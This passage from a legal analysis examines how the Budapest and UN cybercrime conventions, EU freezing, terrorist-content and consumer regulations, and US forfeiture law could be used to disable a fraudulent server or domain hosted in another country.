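Eurojust found problems on the authorities' side before the rules took effect. Agence Europe's *Implementing e-evidence package, Eurojust identifies issues related to notifications* reported that countries had chosen their competent authorities in very different ways and that notifying the host state complicated the deadlines. Eurojust also identified problems with the handling of privileges and immunities, overlap with other international instruments, and technical limits that companies had raised.

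There is little evidence yet of how the orders work in practice. *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), published by the law firm Morrison Foerster on 25 September, said that authorities had begun issuing them, while some countries were still adopting their laws. Specialist cybercrime prosecutors and judges met in late November to discuss how they were adapting, according to Eurojust's *European Judicial Cybercrime Network holds 21st plenary meeting on digital evidence* (2026).

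Better figures should come later. Since August, countries have had to record how many orders they issue, how many the host state refuses and why, and how long the data takes to arrive. They must send the Commission their first figures by 31 March 2027, and the Commission's first public report is due by 30 June 2028.

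## The Budapest and UN cybercrime conventions

European Production Orders work only inside the EU, and the CLOUD Act agreements link the United States with just two countries. Elsewhere, the police in state A would probably turn to a cybercrime treaty. The main one is the Budapest Convention, which gained its 82nd party in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). The United Nations has adopted a second treaty that any country can join. Many articles in both treaties require governments to act at home, such as by making hacking a crime. The articles on cooperation determine what A can ask B to do about the server running the fake-bank fraud.

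### Removing data at home and abroad

Article 19 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), known as the Budapest Convention, covers searches inside a country. Police must be able to copy data and also to "render inaccessible or remove" it. Blocking or removing data is a disabling measure, and it applies to software because the convention defines "computer data" to include programs. If the server were in A, the police could copy the fraudulent program and then remove it.

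The server is in B, so A needs B's help. The Convention lets A ask B to:

- preserve stored data for at least 60 days
- disclose enough traffic data to identify another company that carried a message
- search a computer, "seize or similarly secure" its data, and disclose the data
- collect traffic data or intercept messages live.

Each country must also run a 24-hour contact point to help preserve data, collect evidence, provide legal information and technical advice, and find suspects. None of these provisions mentions switching off a server or suspending a domain name. A separate article lets investigators in one country view data stored in another without that country's permission if the data is public or someone with the authority to disclose it agrees. The article does not give them the right to change the data.

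### Could "similarly secure" mean disable?

The best argument for a power to disable rests on Article 31, which allows requests to "seize or similarly secure" data. Article 19 uses the same phrase to introduce the domestic removal power. The Council of Europe explains in its commentary that "similarly secure" covers other ways in which data is "removed, rendered inaccessible or its control is otherwise taken over". It adds that each country must be able to search and secure data for another country as it can for itself. On this reading, A could ask B's police to search the server, copy the program and remove it.

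The argument against this reading is that Article 31 is about evidence. It lists securing data between searching for it and disclosing it to the requesting country. B must act quickly if the data is at risk of being lost or changed, but the article doesn't require the same speed when a crime is still harming people.

The wider reading has better support, since the Council of Europe expressly included making data inaccessible, but it would help A less than it seems to. The Council of Europe's *Assessing Article 19 Budapest Convention on the search and seizure* (2024), a review by the committee of countries that oversees the Convention, examined how members had implemented the article, using replies from 74 of the 75 parties at the time. Most did not clearly have the power to remove data or make it inaccessible, and those that had it did not seem to use it often. B's police might therefore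 be unable to remove the program even if B wanted to help.

The committee pointed out that without this power, police might have to return an offender's computer with illegal material still on it. It recommended that all parties make sure they have the power and asked them to report on their progress within 18 months. The Council of Europe later sent them a follow-up questionnaire that included this recommendation.

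The committee also reads the power as covering only data that the authorities themselves have accessed, and a footnote excludes orders requiring a service provider to make a website unreachable. B's police could perhaps log in to the server and remove the program, but Article 31 would not support an order telling the hosting company to remove it or the registry in C to suspend the fake bank's domain.

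B's police could also seize the physical server as evidence, which would stop the program. But hosting companies often run many customers' systems on one machine, so seizing it could take innocent businesses offline. The committee suggests that copying the data may be better than seizing a whole system when the data is on a service provider's server. Copying would keep the other customers online, but it wouldn't stop the fraud.

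B's own law sets the conditions for a search. If A and B have no other mutual legal assistance treaty, B can also refuse when it considers the offence political or thinks helping would harm its security or other essential interests. B must give reasons for refusing but faces no penalty. The two countries can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if both agree.

### The Second Additional Protocol

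The Council of Europe opened a Second Additional Protocol for signature in May 2022 to speed up cooperation between the Convention's parties. Its text, in the UK government's *Second Additional Protocol Cybercrime* (2022), adds five main tools:

| Tool | Who receives the request | What investigators get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for domain registration information | Registry or registrar | Details of who registered the name |
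| Disclosure of subscriber information | Service provider | Details of who holds the account |
| Expedited production | Host state, which orders the provider to comply | Subscriber information and traffic data |
| Emergency disclosure | Host state's 24-hour contact point | Stored data, without a full mutual legal assistance request |
| Emergency mutual assistance | Host state | Mutual legal assistance on a faster timetable |

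None of these tools is a suspension order. Lexaris' *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2023) lists the other article headings, which include video hearings and joint investigation teams but no suspension order. As with a European Production Order, a registrar could answer and leave the domain working. It could also decline to answer, because the Protocol allows authorities only to request this information.

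Emergency mutual assistance comes closest to helping A stop the program. It speeds up mutual legal assistance, so if a country can use Article 31 to request a program's removal, an emergency request could get the program removed sooner. But an emergency means a significant and imminent risk to somebody's life or safety, much as in the EU rules, and the fake-bank fraud normally would not pose such a risk.

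The Protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and in April 2026 it had four. Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023, and Hungary followed on 5 February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *CyberSPEX* (2026). Costa Rica was the fourth, according to CADE's *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. The list in eucrim's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* shows 16 signatures between February 2023 and November 2025, but only two ratifications.

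### What the UN treaty adds

Russia started the push for a UN treaty and wanted it to cover offences such as "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities". It got a narrower text on crimes such as hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026). The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

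The final text, in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), borrows heavily from the Budapest Convention. It requires countries to have the same domestic power to remove data or make it inaccessible, and it lets them ask each other to "seize or similarly secure" data. The argument over those words therefore arises again, but the Council of Europe's commentary carries less weight here because it was written for a different treaty. The UN text also keeps the earlier draft's territorial limit on official powers.

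The UN convention goes further than the Budapest Convention on equipment used in crime. Each country must, as far as its legal system allows, be able to confiscate "property, equipment or other instrumentalities" used in crimes under the treaty, including online fraud. If another country asks, it must take measures to trace the equipment and freeze or seize it so that a court can confiscate it later. This is the clearest duty in either treaty to act against a machine at another country's request. The definition of property includes intangible assets, so it might also cover a domain name.

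But freezing a server would not necessarily stop the program running on it. The treaty defines "freezing" and "seizure" together, as temporarily banning the transfer, conversion, disposal or movement of property, or temporarily taking custody or control of it. B could ban the hosting company from selling or moving the server while the program kept running. To stop the program, B's authorities would probably have to take control of the server, and B's own law determines whether they can.

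The hosting company's ownership of the server is another obstacle. If the company rented the server out without knowing about the fraud, it could rely on the treaty's protection for third parties acting in good faith. B may also refuse to cooperate if the property is worth very little, as a cheap server might be.

The treaty's general assistance clause is more flexible. It lists specific kinds of help, such as taking evidence and carrying out searches, and then allows requests for "any other type of assistance that is not contrary to the domestic law" of the country receiving the request. A could use this clause to ask B to make the hosting company switch off the server, or to ask C to make the registry suspend the domain.

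The clause would be useful if B's courts could already order such a shutdown in a local case but needed a treaty basis to do so for another country. It would not give them any new power. The request would also have to relate to an investigation, prosecution or court case, so a shutdown purely to prevent future fraud might fall outside the clause.

If A and B have no other mutual legal assistance treaty, the UN treaty's own procedure applies. B must act as soon as possible and take any deadline A suggests into account as far as it can, but the treaty sets no time limit. B may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its law, if its authorities could not take the same step in a similar local case, or if helping would harm its essential interests. It must consult A before refusing on either of the last two grounds and must give reasons for any refusal.

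The treaty does contain one duty to get content removed. As far as their legal systems allow, countries must take effective steps to ensure that people comply with requests to remove or block child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. This duty would not cover the fake bank's page. It appears in an article on helping victims, which does not specify who may make the requests or require countries to enforce each other's removal orders.

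### Signatures and ratifications

By October 2026, 95 countries had signed the UN treaty, according to a Russian prosecutor quoted in Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026). Estonia had become the 78th signatory in late June, РАПСИ's *Эстония подписала Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026) reports. *International cooperation against cybercrime* (2025) explains that signing does not bind a country to carry out the treaty, which needs 40 parties to enter into force.

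The treaty still appears to be short of that number. In late September, Vietnam's deputy foreign minister urged other countries to ratify it faster, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Việt Nam kêu gọi các quốc gia thành viên LHQ đẩy nhanh* (2026). Even Russia had not ratified it. Meduza reported that the Russian government would send it to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations to some provisions.

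### The human-rights dispute

Critics fear that repressive governments will use the UN treaty against journalists and political opponents abroad, mainly because it requires countries to help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime". The treaty defines this as any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Governments set their own sentences, so a government that punishes insulting the president with five years in prison could ask another country for a critic's messages.

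The provisions that a government could use to disable a server are narrower. The duty to freeze and confiscate equipment applies only to the crimes in the treaty. For other serious crimes, the general assistance clause covers only the collection of evidence. A government could not use either provision to shut down a critic's website merely because its own law made the criticism a serious crime.

A government could instead accuse a critic of a crime that the conventions cover. The offence of illegal access covers entering any part of a computer system "without right", and countries may choose whether to require dishonest intent. A government could use a broad version of that offence against a journalist who looked at files on a badly protected official server. It could then ask the country hosting the journalist's equipment to seize it.

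The wider reading of "similarly secure" would add to the danger because the phrase appears in an article that also applies to evidence of other serious crimes. If that reading allows A to have a fraudulent program removed, a repressive government could try to use it to have a critic's files locked while investigators examined them.

The treaty's supporters can point to several safeguards:

- Nobody may interpret the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights, including free expression.
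- Each country's search and seizure powers must be proportionate and consistent with its obligations under international human rights law, even when it is acting for another country.
- A country has no duty to help if it has substantial grounds for believing that the request is meant to punish somebody for their political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or certain other characteristics.
- A country does not have to hand over personal data if its data protection law forbids it.

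These safeguards would work fairly well if a repressive government sent its request to a country with independent courts and careful officials. They offer much less protection if the receiving country is also repressive, because the treaty lets it refuse a political request but does not expressly require it to. Independent review and the right to a remedy apply only "as appropriate" and under each country's own law. The requesting country can also ask for secrecy, so the journalist may not find out in time to object.

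The Budapest Convention's safeguards have similar weaknesses, although it expressly allows countries to refuse requests about political offences. Its membership rules provide more protection. Most countries outside the Council of Europe can join only if every existing party agrees to invite them. The UN treaty has no such requirement, so it could reach countries that have stayed out of the Budapest Convention, which is its main advantage for police. The European Commission has argued that investigators need to work with a growing number of countries because cybercriminals hide in convenient jurisdictions.

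Governments still disagree about how much outside scrutiny the UN treaty should face. At a session in January 2026, they failed to agree on rules for the conference that will oversee it (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). The disputed rules cover how long campaign groups and other outside observers keep their accreditation, when they may speak, and whether they may refer to the situation in particular countries. If observers cannot name countries, they will struggle to present evidence that a government has misused the treaty.

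The UN will hold a meeting in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol to its cybercrime convention. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information. If a protocol added speech offences to the treaty's list of crimes, governments might be able to use the confiscation rules and the general assistance clause to disable servers that host political criticism.

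## Cross-border freezing and confiscation of servers

The UN treaty's duty to freeze and confiscate equipment has no deadline, and the treaty is not yet in force. A stronger duty has applied inside the EU since December 2020. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1805* (2018) requires member states to carry out each other's freezing and confiscation orders. A freezing order temporarily secures property so that a court can confiscate it later. In urgent cases, the regulation sets time limits of hours rather than days.

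The Regulation binds every member state except Denmark and Ireland, which still use older and weaker EU rules. A freezing order depends on where the property is, whereas a production order depends on where the company has its addressee. Suppose the German police now know that the server running the fake-bank fraud is in a Dutch data centre.

### From a German prosecutor to a Dutch data centre

A freezing order goes to the authorities of the host state, who must carry it out as they would one of their own. The hosting company therefore deals with Dutch officials using Dutch powers, and it cannot shrug the order off as a foreign request. The case would go as follows:

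1. A German prosecutor or judge issues the order and fills in a standard certificate describing the crime, the server and its location. Someone translates it into Dutch or another language the Netherlands accepts. This step has no time limit.
2. The prosecutor sends the certificate directly to the Dutch authority and marks it as urgent. The Dutch authority has 48 hours to decide whether to recognise the order.
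3. It then has another 48 hours to take "the concrete measures necessary" to carry it out.
4. The Dutch authority informs the hosting company without delay, unless Germany has asked it to wait. The company can challenge the recognition in a Dutch court, but not the reasons for the order, which are a matter for the German courts.
5. The server stays frozen until the Dutch authority has dealt with a German confiscation order or Germany withdraws the freeze. There is no maximum period.
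6. If a German court orders confiscation, the Dutch authority has 45 days to decide whether to recognise that order. It can afterwards sell the server or transfer it to Germany.

The server should therefore be frozen within four days of the certificate's arrival. For the 48-hour limits to apply, Germany must have legitimate grounds to believe that somebody will soon remove or destroy the property, or must point to the needs of its investigation or proceedings. Continuing harm to victims isn't a ground in itself, but the first test should be met if a fraudster can wipe the server remotely at any moment.

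If the request isn't urgent, the Dutch authority only has to act "without delay" and as fast as in a similar Dutch case. The European Commission's *Application of Regulation (EU) 2018/1805* (2026), which drew on replies from 19 of the 25 participating countries, cites Eurojust's finding that countries took between 10 days and several months on average. The countries that replied reported no particular difficulty with the 48-hour limits. If the Dutch authority missed one of these limits, it would have to explain why and discuss a new schedule, but the Regulation sets no penalty.

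### Few grounds for refusal

The Dutch authority may refuse to freeze the server on much the same grounds that allow a host state to refuse a European Production Order. It may also refuse if the certificate is incomplete or clearly wrong and Germany has not corrected it.

The Netherlands normally cannot object that the conduct is legal there if the offence is serious enough and falls into one of 32 listed categories, which include fraud and computer-related crime. It can still object if part of the conduct took place on Dutch territory. Germany and the European Parliament had pushed for a human-rights exception. The fundamental-rights ground was the compromise, and eucrim's *Spotlight Regulation on Freezing and Confiscation Orders* explains that the final wording limits it to exceptional situations.

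A country also cannot refuse to freeze an asset because of its low value. This helps in the fraud example, because a cheap server can do a great deal of damage. However, several countries complained to the European Commission that freezing some assets cost them more than the assets were worth.

### Whether a server is an instrumentality

The Regulation treats any property as an instrumentality if someone used, or intended to use, all or part of it to commit a crime. A server that runs the fraudulent program easily qualifies, even if it also has legitimate uses. Property may be "corporeal or incorporeal", so the fake bank's domain name might qualify too. The certificate has a box for property registered in the receiving country, which would suit a domain whose registry is there.

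The Court of Justice of the European Union may yet narrow the concept of an instrumentality. A Bulgarian court has asked it whether a car is an instrumentality of driving after drinking or taking drugs, according to eucrim's *Case C-655/24*. A server that sends fraudulent messages is a more conventional tool of crime than the car in that case, so the answer probably won't matter much for servers.

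The police may not have to find the fraudster first. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest March 2026* (2026) summarises the Court's first ruling on the Regulation, which concerned shares owned by a Croatian company. A Slovenian court had acquitted all four defendants but confiscated the shares as the proceeds of a different crime, for which nobody had been indicted. The Court of Justice held that the Regulation covers such an order. If German law allowed a court to confiscate the server without convicting anyone, the Netherlands could not object to the lack of a conviction.

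### Freezing a server without stopping it

A freezing order under the Regulation must aim to prevent the "destruction, transformation, removal, transfer or disposal" of property. That list does not include use, and people can often keep using frozen property. American law, for instance, generally lets the occupants of a house stay while the government tries to confiscate it. On a narrow reading, a freeze could therefore leave the program running, as it could under the UN treaty.

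There are two arguments for going further. The first is that the changes a running program makes to a server's files look like "transformation", and a copy of the data, though enough for a preservation order, does not secure the original for confiscation. The second, more practical argument is that a server is not safe from destruction while the suspect can log in and erase it. The Dutch authority would have good reason to cut off that access, and probably to disconnect the machine.

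Dutch law governs how the authority carries out the freeze. Germany can use the certificate to request specific steps, and the Netherlands may not replace the freeze with another measure without Germany's consent. But the Regulation does not expressly require anyone to switch off a server.

The order's purpose is a tighter limit, because Germany must be seeking the freeze "with a view to the confiscation" of the server. A prosecutor who wanted to stop the fraud but did not plan to confiscate anything could not use the Regulation. Some countries have faced the same limit when they wanted to freeze assets solely to compensate victims, and the European Commission confirms that the Regulation does not cover such requests.

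### The innocent hosting company

The fraudster rents the server, but the hosting company owns it and may know nothing about the fraud. The Regulation protects the company better against confiscation than against freezing. The Dutch authority can refuse a confiscation order if the rights of affected parties make it impossible to execute the order under Dutch law. It has no such ground for refusing a freezing order, so it might have to freeze a server that it could not confiscate.

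Eurojust told the European Commission of cases in which authorities refused a freeze because they wanted to protect third parties, but gave another reason, such as an incomplete certificate. Countries have proposed adding an explicit ground for refusal to protect owners who acted in good faith.

The owner has a strong position at the confiscation stage. In a 2021 case about a driver who used a lorry to smuggle coins, the Court of Justice held that an earlier EU law did not allow countries to confiscate such a vehicle from an owner acting in good faith. If the same reasoning protects the hosting company, a freeze of its machine has a weak legal basis from the start, because the confiscation it is meant to prepare for may never be lawful.

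The company would still have to defend itself in Germany. In the case about the shares, the Croatian company had not appealed in Slovenia. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company therefore could not rely on the human-rights ground in Croatia, provided it had received enough of the judgment, in a language it understood, to appeal. The exception is for owners who could not realistically have used the Slovenian remedies.

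Other customers on the same machine may also count as affected people if Dutch law treats the freeze as directly harming their rights in that machine. They could then go to court, but the Dutch authority doesn't have to inform them until after the freeze, when their websites may already be offline. If the Netherlands had to pay them damages, Germany would normally have to reimburse it, which gives German prosecutors a financial reason to describe the target narrowly.

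### Rented virtual machines

Taking away hardware made more sense when criminals owned it. Many customers now rent a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares a physical machine with others. Seizing the physical machine can then go wrong in several ways:

- The hosting company's systems may have moved the virtual machine to other hardware since the prosecutor filled in the certificate. The host state need not carry out an order for property that it cannot find at the stated location.
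- The customer's files may be on separate storage equipment, so the police could carry off a machine with little of the fraud on it.
- Some hosting systems respond to a hardware failure by restarting the affected virtual machines elsewhere. The police could unplug the right machine and see the fraud resume a few minutes later.

A much better approach would be for the hosting company to pause the virtual machine, save its disk and working memory, and lock the customer out. This stops the program and preserves evidence that a power cut would destroy, without affecting other customers on the same server. It also avoids most of the ownership problem, because Germany would be targeting the fraudster's files and rental rights instead of the company's hardware. The Regulation's definition of property seems wide enough for this, but Dutch law determines whether Dutch authorities can seize a virtual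 machine in this way.

The fraudster could still start a saved copy with another host. If the police know about the other servers, Germany can send certificates to several countries at once and ask them to act on the same day. A copy the police don't know about would need a new certificate, and freezing it could take up to four more days after that certificate arrived.

### Securing the server as evidence

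German authorities could instead use a European Investigation Order, whose rules on provisional measures let them ask the Netherlands to prevent the destruction, transformation, removal, transfer or disposal of an item that may serve as evidence. The Dutch authority should decide within 24 hours "wherever practicable", compared with 48 hours for an urgent freezing order.

*Directive 2014/41/EU* (European Parliament and Council, 2014), which created the order, uses almost the same wording as the Regulation but limits these measures to gathering evidence. It also lets the host state choose a less intrusive measure that would achieve the same result. If a copy of the disk is enough for a trial, the Dutch police can take one and leave the server running.

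The European Parliament and Council recognised that the two purposes are sometimes hard to separate and that an item's role may change during a case. They let the issuing authority decide whether an item is evidence. A German prosecutor could therefore first protect the server as evidence and also send a freezing order. The two procedures use separate forms, and countries have suggested a way to link them.

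### The American route

If the server were in Virginia, Germany would have to rely on section 2467 of the U.S. Code's *Fines, Penalties and Forfeitures* (2018), because American courts do not normally enforce foreign criminal law. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied that rule against Brazil, which had claimed $6.8 million based on a Brazilian forfeiture judgment, but recognised section 2467 as an exception. Countries qualify for the exception if they have joined the UN's drug-trafficking convention or have a forfeiture agreement with the United States.

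Under this section, Germany has to ask the Justice Department to seek a restraining order on the server, because it cannot go to an American court itself. The department can support its application with a sworn statement giving a reasonable basis to believe that a German court will order forfeiture. Alternatively, the Attorney General can certify a German restraining order for the American court to register and enforce.

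In July, the D.C. Circuit (2010) agreed with a lower court that U.S. judges could freeze property only after a foreign court had ordered its forfeiture. Congress rewrote the section that December, and a judge can now issue a restraining order before the foreign proceedings begin.

The section sets no deadline for the Justice Department or the court to act. It does limit how long an order lasts if German proceedings have not started, using time limits from American civil forfeiture law. In that case, a judge can freeze the server for up to 14 days without notice, or for up to 90 days after giving the owner a chance to be heard, and can extend either period. As in the EU, the aim is to keep the property available for forfeiture, and a restraining order would not necessarily stop the program.

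The Attorney General decides whether to send a final German judgment to court, and nobody can appeal that decision. The court must enforce the judgment unless the German proceedings were unfair, the German court lacked jurisdiction, the owner did not get proper notice, or the judgment was obtained by fraud.

An owner's innocence is not on that list. In domestic civil forfeiture cases, the U.S. Code protects owners who did not know about the crime, or who did all they reasonably could to stop it once they learned of it, for instance by telling the police and withdrawing the offender's permission to use the property. That rule gives a hosting company a reason to cut off a fraudulent customer. If the confiscation judgment comes from Germany, however, the company would probably have to prove its innocence there, because the American court must accept the facts stated in the judgment.

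### Use of the EU orders

The European Commission collected these figures for December 2021 to December 2024:

| | Freezing orders | Confiscation orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognised | Over 2,700 | Over 800 |
| Reported as executed | Over 1,500 | 370 |
| Refused | Over 200 | Over 100 |

The true numbers are probably higher, since two countries never sent any data and six sent data for only some years. Prosecutors clearly use the system, and outright refusals are fairly rare. Most refusals of freezing orders are due to incomplete or incorrect certificates. None of the 13 countries that gave detailed reasons had refused a freeze on human-rights grounds.

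Missing property is a bigger problem. One country estimated that its authorities could not find the property, or found almost nothing of value, in about 60% of freezing requests, and seven other countries described similar experiences. Virtual machines could make this worse because they are easier to move than most property.

The Commission does not break down its figures by type of property, and the Regulation does not require countries to report that breakdown. The review deals mainly with money and goods, such as bank accounts and resold items that were obtained by fraud. It offers no evidence that a freezing order has ever stopped a running server.

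## EU orders to remove content or disable websites in another member state

Freezing orders keep property available for confiscation, so they stop a server only incidentally. Two other EU laws deal directly with removing content or disabling websites across borders. Under the Terrorist Content Online Regulation, an authority in one member state can order a company in another to remove terrorist content within an hour. The Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation is much slower but allows broader action. One state can ask another to stop a harmful business, if necessary by disabling its website or deleting its domain name.

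These laws show that states can agree on cross-border disabling measures, but both cover narrow categories of harm and depend on institutions that the member states already share.

### Removal within one hour

*Regulation (EU) 2021/784 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) has applied since June 2022. It covers companies that store material for users and make it public, such as social networks, video sites and file-sharing services. As with European Production Orders, a company based outside the EU must comply if it has a substantial connection to a member state.

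Terrorist content includes material that incites or threatens terrorist offences, recruits people to take part in them, or explains how to make weapons or carry out attacks. The Regulation exempts material published for journalism, education, art or research, as well as controversial views on political questions.

Each country decides whether a court, a regulator or the police will issue its removal orders. In Germany, the Federal Criminal Police Office does so. If its officers found bomb-making instructions on a Dutch file-sharing site, the case would go as follows:

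1. If the office has never sent this company a removal order, it explains the procedure and deadlines at least 12 hours beforehand. It can skip this step in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to someone's life.
2. It sends the order to the company's contact point, with the exact web address of the material and the reasons for treating it as terrorist content. The Dutch authority gets a copy at the same time.
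3. The company removes the material, or blocks access to it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving the order.
4. The company reports when it did this and keeps a copy of the material for six months, in case it has to restore it or investigators need it.
5. The Dutch authority has 72 hours to review the order if it wants to.

The one-hour deadline can be paused only for practical reasons, such as a technical failure beyond the company's control, or an order that contains an obvious error or too little information to find the material. Disagreeing with the German police about whether the material is terrorist content does not pause the deadline.

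The order covers only access from the member states, so a company can comply without deleting the instructions worldwide. People elsewhere might still be able to read them.

### Review and reinstatement

The Dutch authority reviews whether the order "seriously or manifestly" breaches the Regulation or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The company can request a review within 48 hours of receiving the order, and the person who posted the material can request one within 48 hours of receiving the reasons for the removal or a copy of the order. The authority must then decide within 72 hours.

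If the Dutch authority finds a serious or manifest breach, the order loses its legal effect and the company must restore the material immediately, unless it violates the site's own rules. The company must remove the material before the host state has had a chance to object, unlike with most production orders for message content.

That sequence makes some sense because a company can restore a deleted page from a saved copy, but nothing can restore the privacy of messages the police have already read. Restoring a page does not always repair the damage, however. For example, if the police mistakenly removed a video about a protest planned for the next day, getting it back three days later would be little help to the organisers.

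The company and the person who posted the material can also challenge the order in court, but only in Germany. Dutch courts can hear challenges to the Dutch authority's review decision. The company must normally make information about the removal available to the person who posted the material, but the German police can forbid this for six weeks on public security grounds and extend the ban by another six.

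### Penalties for refusal

A company that systematically or persistently misses the one-hour deadline can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, which would be €200,000 for a host with a turnover of €5 million. For refusing a European Production Order, countries must set a maximum fine of at least half that. Countries decide the penalties for less serious failures, and must take a company's size and finances into account.

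The host state imposes the fine, so the German police would rely on the Dutch authorities to punish a Dutch company. A company from outside the EU must appoint a legal representative in a member state. If it doesn't, every member state has jurisdiction to penalise it, although collecting a fine could be difficult if the company has no assets in the EU.

A company that receives two or more final removal orders within 12 months may also face longer-term duties. The host state may decide that the company's service is exposed to terrorist content, and the company must then take its own measures to protect the service, such as hiring more moderators or making it easier for users to report material. The authorities cannot use this procedure to make the company adopt automated filters or monitor everything its users post.

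### Orders, referrals and reviews

Member states were slow to start using the system. In January 2023, the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 of them for failing to designate authorities and meet related duties (European Commission, 2024). Agence Europe's *Removal of terrorist content online* (2024) reported that member states had issued 349 orders by the end of 2023, and that orders increased after the Hamas attack of 7 October, particularly those from Germany.

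The number of removal orders has since grown substantially. Member states issued more than 3,400 between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026), which cites a European Commission evaluation. As of April 2025, companies had removed the material in 92% of cases.

This is strong evidence that the orders usually work, but it does not show how often companies met the one-hour deadline. Some of the other 8% may have failed because of technical problems or errors in the orders, rather than because companies refused to comply.

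German authorities routinely use the power across borders. heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) reports that the German police issued 245 orders in 2025, including 203 to companies outside Germany. Companies failed to carry out only 0.8% of the orders, or about two. Germany had issued roughly twice as many orders in 2024 as in 2025. Irish police issued their first order in 2025, and the company took the material down, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

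Authorities rely far more on referrals than on binding orders. A referral alerts a company to content and lets the company decide whether its own rules allow that content. Member states sent almost 190,000 referrals between July 2023 and October 2026, about 56 for every binding order. They used PERCI, a Europol platform that handles both referrals and orders.

National authorities must publish how many cross-border orders they review each year. The EU-wide totals reported by The Brussels Times cover orders and removals, but not reviews or reversals by host states. The 92% removal rate therefore does not measure how well the 72-hour review catches mistakes. A low number of reversals would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the orders were sound or that few people asked for a review.

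### Infrastructure outside the Regulation

The one-hour rule applies to companies that store public material for the users who post it. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, the European Union says that the following services should fall outside it:

- internet access and other services that only carry data, as well as temporary caching
- registries, registrars and DNS providers
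- payment services and protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic
- email and private messaging
- cloud infrastructure that serves the people posting material only indirectly.

The last exclusion can make it hard to tell who should receive an order. If a propagandist rents space directly from a hosting company to publish a website, the company may have to remove a page. But if somebody else rents a server from a cloud company to run a public forum where the propagandist posts, the order should go to the forum's operator. If the operator ignored it, the authorities could not use the Regulation to make the cloud company switch off the forum.

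None of this would help with the fake-bank fraud, which isn't terrorist content. Even if a similar program were publishing terrorist propaganda, a removal order would cover only the propaganda at a particular web address. The program would keep running and could publish the same text at a new address, and the police would then need another order. They could not order the registry to suspend the program's domain or the address holder to cut off its connection.

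### Disabling websites to protect consumers

Consumer authorities can go further. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sets out the minimum powers that every member state must make available to enforce EU consumer laws. They include three ways of acting against an "online interface", which can be a website, part of one or an app:

- removing content, restricting access to the interface, or ordering it to display a warning to consumers
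- ordering a hosting company to remove, disable or restrict access to it
- where appropriate, ordering a registry or registrar to delete the domain name and let the authority register it.

Because the authority can take the name itself, a fraudster cannot simply register it again after the deletion.

The authority can use these three powers only if no other effective means would stop the infringement, and only to avoid a risk of serious harm to consumers' collective interests. It would normally try other measures first, such as accepting a promise from the business to stop, ordering it to stop, or imposing a fine. Authorities can also take interim measures when consumers face serious harm. Some countries let the authority act directly, while others require it to apply to a court.

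### A duty to act for another state

If a web shop based in the Netherlands took German customers' money and delivered nothing, the German consumer authority could ask its Dutch counterpart, through a Dutch liaison office, to stop the shop. The Dutch authority must take all necessary and proportionate measures "without delay" and within six months, unless it gives specific reasons for needing longer.

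The German authority can demand that the infringement stop, but the Dutch authority chooses the measure. It might shut down the website or decide that a fine is enough. If the registry for the shop's domain were in France, the Dutch authority could not simply order it to delete the name and might need French help.

The Dutch authority may refuse a request for enforcement, after consulting the German one, in only a few situations:

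- Dutch prosecutors or courts are already dealing with the same infringement by the same business, or have already done so.
- A Dutch authority has already started or completed its own action to stop it.
- A proper investigation finds no infringement.
- The German authority has not supplied the necessary information.
- The business has promised to stop by a set date that has not yet passed.

The Dutch authority must give the German authority and the European Commission its reasons for refusing. If the two authorities disagree, either can ask the Commission for an opinion. The Regulation provides for penalties against businesses and for failure to comply with an authority's orders, but not for fines against an authority that takes too long.

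The six-month limit is long for a fraud that is still running. It covers the whole process of investigating and stopping a business, so an authority can move faster, but an applicant can't count on getting a website taken down within a week. When a business harms consumers in several countries, the authorities can launch a coordinated action by consensus and try to enforce the law simultaneously.

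These rules may not cover a fake bank page that only steals passwords, because they define an online interface as something a trader uses to offer goods or services. A fraudulent web shop or a site selling fake loans would fit the definition much better. If prosecutors in the host state had already started a case against the people behind the site, the consumer authority could leave the matter to the prosecutors.

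### A common form under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's general 2022 law on online intermediaries, helps authorities communicate with companies about other illegal content. Article 9 lists what an order should contain, including its legal basis, reasons and territorial scope, the location of the material, and how to challenge the order. The company must tell the authority without undue delay whether and when it acted, and it must also inform the affected customer. Article 9 covers registries and registrars as well as hosts.

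But Article 9 does not give authorities any new power to issue orders. A German court that wanted a Dutch company to disable the fraudulent program would need a power under other EU or German law. Article 9 would then standardise the order and require the company to reply, but it would not set a deadline for disabling the program or oblige the company to obey. The company could satisfy Article 9 by replying that it had done nothing, and any penalty for refusing the order would have to come from other law.

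The Act gives the European Commission strong powers to supervise very large platforms, including the power to fine them. A text published by EU Monitor, a website on EU affairs, calls the one-hour duty in the rules on terrorist content an "even more powerful tool".

### Why member states accepted these powers

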